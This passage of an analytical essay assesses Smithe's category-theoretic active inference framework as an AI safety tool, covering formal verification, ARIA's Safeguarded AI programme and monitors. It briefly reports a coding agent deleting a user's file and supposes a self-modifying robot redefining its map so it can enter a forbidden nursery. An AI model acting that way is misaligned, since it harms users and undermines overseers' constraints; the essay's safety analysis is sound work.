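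The replies concede a good deal. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the derivations are largely correct and that the usual, state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that Aguilera and colleagues have found an ambiguity, but argue that the critics misinterpret surprise and free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. The abstract for Ramstead's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), due in September at the University of Twente, says that the principle "has yet to live up to the hype" in some respects.

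The philosophical dispute is whether Markov blankets are real boundaries. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are tools for analysing a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that Pearl blankets have empirical support but can't settle many philosophical questions, and that Friston blankets could settle them only with strong extra assumptions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, and propose a continuum between the two.

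In *Polynomial Life*, Smithe expected polynomials to clear up much of the confusion about Markov blankets. They do make a model's boundary precise, but the modeller chooses the polynomial, so it can't show where a physical system's boundary lies.

These objections threaten the universality conjecture much more than the rest of Smithe's work. Biehl and colleagues say their critique doesn't affect approaches that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start. The Laplace doctrine is one such approach, because Smithe builds free-energy descent into the system.

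### When a system can be read as a reasoner

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, also use category theory, but they start from a given machine and ask whether its states can be interpreted as beliefs. An interpretation consists of a model of a hidden world and a map from the machine's states to beliefs about that world. It is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the corresponding belief changes as Bayes' rule requires.

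One of their examples is a machine that sees a series of heads and tails and stores only how many more heads than tails it has seen. One can read it as working out which of two biases a coin has. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability either 2/3 or 1/3, and the two start out equally likely. Each head doubles the odds of the first bias and each tail halves them, so a stored value of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or a belief of 0.8 in the first bias. If the biases are instead 3/4 and 1/4, each head triples the odds, and the same stored value means a belief of 0.9. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the machine's workings favours either.

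This casts doubt on the idea of a canonical game. If an adjunction exists, it must give either one of these readings or a reading that contains them all. Virgo and colleagues also show that many machines have only trivial interpretations. A finite machine has a nontrivial one only if some changes of state are impossible under some inputs, so a machine noisy enough to jump from any state to any other has only trivial ones. They leave open whether Friston's principle, which is about approximate inference in continuous time, could be put in the same form.

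Unlike the versions of the principle they discuss, their approach doesn't require the machine and its environment to have settled into a statistically steady state. The machine's model is separate from the real world, so its beliefs can be consistent but wrong, as the woman's are when the door is locked.

Their consistency condition would be a natural addition to Definition A1. It would exclude the controller that always believes the door is open with probability 0.5, because seeing the door should change that belief. It would still allow the thermostat, because a one-state model leaves nothing to learn. Virgo and colleagues consider only machines that take in information and suggest reserving the word "agent" for machines whose interpretation also includes deliberate actions and perhaps goals.

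## Does the framework help with AI alignment?

The case for the framework as a safety tool comes almost entirely from *Structured Active Inference*, where Smithe claims that a computer could type-check an agent's policies, that people could write its goals and constraints as formal predicates, that manager agents could pass specifications to the agents they coordinate, and that *meta-agents* could change their own structure. He calls the paper an announcement of work in progress and develops some claims much further than others.

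| Claim | What Smithe constructs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Typed policies | Interfaces that offer only valid actions | A working type checker |
| Goals as predicates | A general setting for logic, with one basic example | A language for goals and constraints |
| Manager agents | Rules for exchanging actions and observations | A way to pass down specifications |
| Meta-agents | An interface whose actions are changes of structure | A worked example, and a rule for preserving constraints |

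The full paper that he promised still doesn't seem to have appeared.

### Type-checked policies

The polynomial interface in the door example rules out walking through a closed door. A type checker could similarly check that the steps of a whole plan fit together. Smithe also describes a calculator's interface, in which plus and times each take two inputs, minus takes one and a number takes none. An agent built for this interface can't ask the calculator to add a single number, and similar interfaces would rule out malformed requests to other software.

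These checks reject plans that make no sense, but they can still accept dangerous ones. Walking through an open door into a burning corridor has the right type, and so does deleting a file that exists. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) describes how a coding agent, Claude Code, deleted a file while the computer scientist Erik Meijer was distracted. Meijer wants agents, before they act, to produce a program that people can inspect, with a checkable proof. Such a proof can prevent harm only if someone states what the program must not do.

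A designer can put part of that statement into the interface. Suppose the woman can tell whether an open doorway is clear or burning, and the interface lets her walk through only if it is clear. The interface changes from y² + y to y² + 2y, and a plan to walk into the fire no longer type-checks. But this works only if the designer thought of fire and the woman can see the fire from the room.

### Goals as predicates

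A predicate is a statement that is true or false of a system, or true to some degree. In Smithe's proposed logic, each generative model has its own predicates, and a translation between models also translates the predicates. He constructs only one example, an agent's prior over hidden states. For richer predicates, he refers readers to a textbook on categorical logic, whose methods someone would still have to adapt to his setting.

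Suppose someone does this and writes the constraint "she reaches the street unhurt with probability at least 0.99". Her model gives her a 0.005 chance of slipping on the step, so the plan to walk out satisfies the constraint, and a computer can prove it. Overnight the step ices over and the real chance of slipping rises to 0.2. The proof is still correct, but it is about her generative model, not the generative process, which here is the real street.

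If the model's probabilities for a whole plan are never wrong by more than ε, the real chance of harm is at most 0.005 + ε. But errors can add up over time. If the model may be wrong by 0.001 at each step, a five-step plan could use up the whole remaining margin of 0.005. This worst case is also more likely than it sounds, because a controller that searches for plans that do well in the model will tend to find plans for which the model underestimates the chance of harm.

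Someone also has to choose the right predicate. Nobody can define "unhurt" in a model that has no state for burns, and if the predicate covers only one person, a plan can satisfy it by pushing her neighbour down the stairs.

### Managers and meta-agents

Smithe works out manager agents in the most detail. A manager has its own generative model and controller. It sends actions to its subordinates' models and sends observations to their controllers, and it receives their predictions and chosen actions in return. From outside, the group looks like a single agent with one interface. Smithe says a computer could, in principle, carry out the whole construction.

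However, only actions and observations pass between the levels. To tell a heater to stay below some limit, a manager has to encode the limit as an observation, and a subordinate can have the right type and still ignore it. Smithe's claim about passing down specifications therefore depends on the logic he hasn't yet built.

Meta-agents are more speculative. A meta-agent acts by changing an agent's interface and model, and Smithe imagines that it might seek the structure that best explains its observations. If it can also choose what it observes, it might choose an interface with only one possible observation, which would have probability 1 and so zero surprise. Expected free energy also rewards gathering information, which may prevent this, but Smithe doesn't work out how that reward balances against reducing surprise.

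An agent that can change itself might also drop its constraints. Moby-Dick (2026), in *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a discussion on a category theory server, raises this worry about any system that can modify its own code. Suppose a household robot that must not enter the nursery simplifies its map by merging the nursery and the landing into one region, "upstairs". Categorical logic offers two standard ways to translate the rule, which correspond to "there exists" and "for all". Under "there exists", all of upstairs is forbidden because the nursery was, so the robot can no longer use the landing. Under "for all", upstairs is allowed because the landing was, so the robot can enter the nursery. Setting out the choice this plainly is useful, but somebody still has to make it, and Smithe doesn't apply this logic to meta-agents.

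### From safe parts to a safe whole

Like every method of formal verification, Smithe's approach needs an accurate model and a good specification. It could, however, make larger systems practical to verify. Ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. If people could check each component separately and then check only the connections, the work would grow far more slowly as components are added.

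*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) proves a rule for when a system made of components is safe. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. The whole system is safe if every component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees together with assumptions about the outside world.

For example, suppose a room must never get warmer than 25 degrees, and its temperature changes each hour according to

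new temperature = 0.8 × old temperature + 0.2 × outside temperature + heat

If the room starts at 25 degrees or below, the outside temperature is at most 15, and the heater adds at most 2 degrees, the new temperature is at most 20 + 3 + 2 = 25, so the room stays safe. Any heater guaranteed to add at most 2 degrees can therefore be connected without rechecking the room. If someone adds a second heater with the same guarantee, the check on the connections fails, because the two together could add 4 degrees. Each heater was safe alone, which is what Smithe means when he says that the satisfaction of a constraint depends on context. A manager could fix the problem by limiting each heater to 1 degree.

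The guarantee no longer holds if the outside temperature reaches 20 degrees. The new temperature could then be 26, even though every component is working as specified. The guarantee would also fail if the system encountered a person or an attacker whose behaviour the assumptions did not cover.

Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to later work, and they don't cite Smithe. But their work and Smithe's both build on Myers's categorical systems theory, and both use interfaces that let the available actions depend on what the agent observes. Capucci and Myers's rule also covers partially observable Markov processes, which are closely related to Smithe's generative models. Someone could probably apply the rule to Smithe's agents, although nobody appears to have done so.

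Learning makes this harder, because a certificate covers a component only as it was when someone checked it, and the component's neighbours may keep changing it afterwards. Hedges's conjecture concerns this kind of interaction between parts. He conjectures that a system may never reach true beliefs if it learns to predict and infer together.

### Guaranteed safe AI and ARIA

Smithe connects his logic to *guaranteed safe AI*, a proposal that David "davidad" Dalrymple and others published a month before his paper. This approach requires a world model, a specification of acceptable behaviour, and a proof that the AI system meets that specification in the world model. Smithe's generative model could serve as the world model and his goal predicates as the specification. But in active inference the generative model belongs to the agent, which may have learned it. A safety engineer would want a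 world model that people can audit separately, because otherwise any mistakes the agent makes about the world would carry over into its safety case.

Dalrymple took the proposal to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems against mathematical guarantees before deployment. In November 2025, ARIA stopped funding specialised machine learning and put more into mathematical tools that any AI system could use. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme changed because frontier models had improved faster than expected.

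Nora Ammann has since become programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. Ammann's revised programme thesis, in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into the tools. It also gives a political reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now describes a programme focused on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

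The programme still depends heavily on category theory. Ammann calls "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" the programme's bet for combining different kinds of model. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), John Baez says he thinks the programme uses category theory because software based on general, abstract mathematics is both more flexible and easier to verify.

Smithe cites ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, but there is no sign that ARIA funds, uses or cites his work. The programme's tooling page lists 22 theory projects, whose leaders include Myers, Capucci and the agent foundations researcher Vanessa Kosoy, but not Smithe. The page doesn't name every team member, so he could have a minor role. Ammann's reading list includes the paper by Capucci and Myers but nothing by Smithe.

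Ammann also accepts much of the criticism above. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine carefully. She also wants monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model. Active inference could help with this, because surprise already measures that fit. If the woman slips on the step that was safe according to her model, the surprise is −log 0.005, or about 5.3 nats, which should be enough to set off an alarm, though only after she has slipped.

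### Do today's AI systems fit the definition?

A large language model is a single trained network, with no explicit generative model or separate controller. Any beliefs it has are somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. It can still meet Definition A1, in the same trivial way as the thermostat. If the observation is the whole transcript so far, the action is the next word, and random sampling is switched off, then the network gives one action for each transcript, which is a policy. Adding a generative model that has a single hidden state and always predicts the same transcript satisfies the definition.

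A more useful fit would need evidence from inside the network. Suppose a language model bets on the coin from Virgo and colleagues' example, which favours either heads or tails by 2 to 1. After two more heads than tails, its belief that the coin favours heads should be 0.8, and another head should raise it to 0.889. Researchers could look for a quantity in the activations that follows these values, then change the activations to encode 0.2 and see whether the model starts betting on tails. This last step matters because the activations might contain a belief that the network never uses. The coin is an easy case because researchers know which hidden variable to look for, whereas they would have to guess for a model that drafts contracts or runs a laboratory.

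No published experiment seems to apply Smithe's definition to a real AI system. The closest work defines typed interfaces for language models but doesn't address their internals. Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, uses category theory to design a language for connecting language models. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes language-model agents with the same polynomial interfaces that Smithe uses, though the paper's survey of related work doesn't mention him. Banu supplies software with 1,813 tests and proves that certain wirings reduce errors, such as those that require a second approval for an action.

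How much a second approval helps depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of bad actions independently, both miss only 1%. If they always fail together, both miss 10%, which is a real concern when the checkers are copies of one model. Banu's bounds account for such correlations. Banu also states that composition preserves types and structure by construction, but that the quality of the agents' behaviour has to be tested. In the benchmarks, combining components mostly did no harm, but there was one negative case.

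### Learning what people want

People have to write Smithe's predicates, but another group at VERSES, including Friston, would rather have agents work out what people want. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent's world model contains its preferences. An AI system that inferred a person's world model would therefore also learn what that person wants, and could act to bring it about. The paper contrasts this with formulating safeguards on behaviour. As an illustration, it sketches a mathematical version of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, in which an agent acts cautiously to minimise the ill-being of others.

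The calculation uses expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the relative entropy between the distribution of outcomes an action is predicted to produce and the distribution someone prefers. Suppose a household robot infers that the woman's preferred distribution gives a warm room a probability of 0.9. Lighting the stove would make the room warm with probability 0.95, and opening the window would leave it warm with probability 0.1. Lighting the stove therefore has a risk of 0.02 nats, and opening the window has a risk of 1.76 nats. If both actions have the same ambiguity, the robot lights the stove.

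Suppose the robot has only seen her sitting in the cold, because she had run out of wood. It may infer that she wants a 0.1 probability of the room being warm. Opening the window then has zero risk, so the robot opens it. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to separate what people want from what they can do or expect to happen. Active inference makes this especially awkward because it puts expectations and preferences in the same model.

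Da Costa and colleagues present their paper as a roadmap. They cite AXIOM, a system that mastered arcade games within 10,000 steps, as evidence that agents can learn world models efficiently. But success at arcade games doesn't show that an agent can learn what a person wants. The two proposals might work better together, with a few written constraints, such as "don't open the window when it is freezing", limiting what an agent may do while it learns someone's preferences.

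### Reception

Alignment researchers have said very little about Smithe's work. One of the few direct responses is a set of reading-group notes linked to a talk Smithe gave in August 2024. In the notes, a participant reports following the general idea but not all of the mathematics.

In the March 2026 discussion on the category theory server, Moby-Dick asked who else was using category theory for alignment. Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI, but said it wasn't exactly about alignment, because it aims to let people tell an AI system precisely what they want and check that it does just that. Jonty Male pointed to agent foundations, where he said researchers increasingly use tools from applied category theory. Nobody mentioned Smithe. This is weak evidence because the discussion was short, but one might have expected his name to come up.

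Other comments are about category theory or active inference in general. In *Category Theory*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Brown argues that category theory can make AI systems more interpretable and adaptable. A LessWrong post, *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, presents work that distinguishes reactive behaviour from the behaviour of agents that model the consequences of their actions. The work also treats behaviour driven by a preferred end state as intentional. These distinctions could help separate a thermostat from a person, which Definition A1 doesn't do.

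*What active inference still can't do* disputes the claim that active inference has solved the *frame problem*, which is how an agent picks out what is relevant and ignores everything else. The criticism isn't aimed at Smithe, but it also applies to his typed interfaces, because someone has to decide what each interface includes, for example a fire but not the colour of a door.
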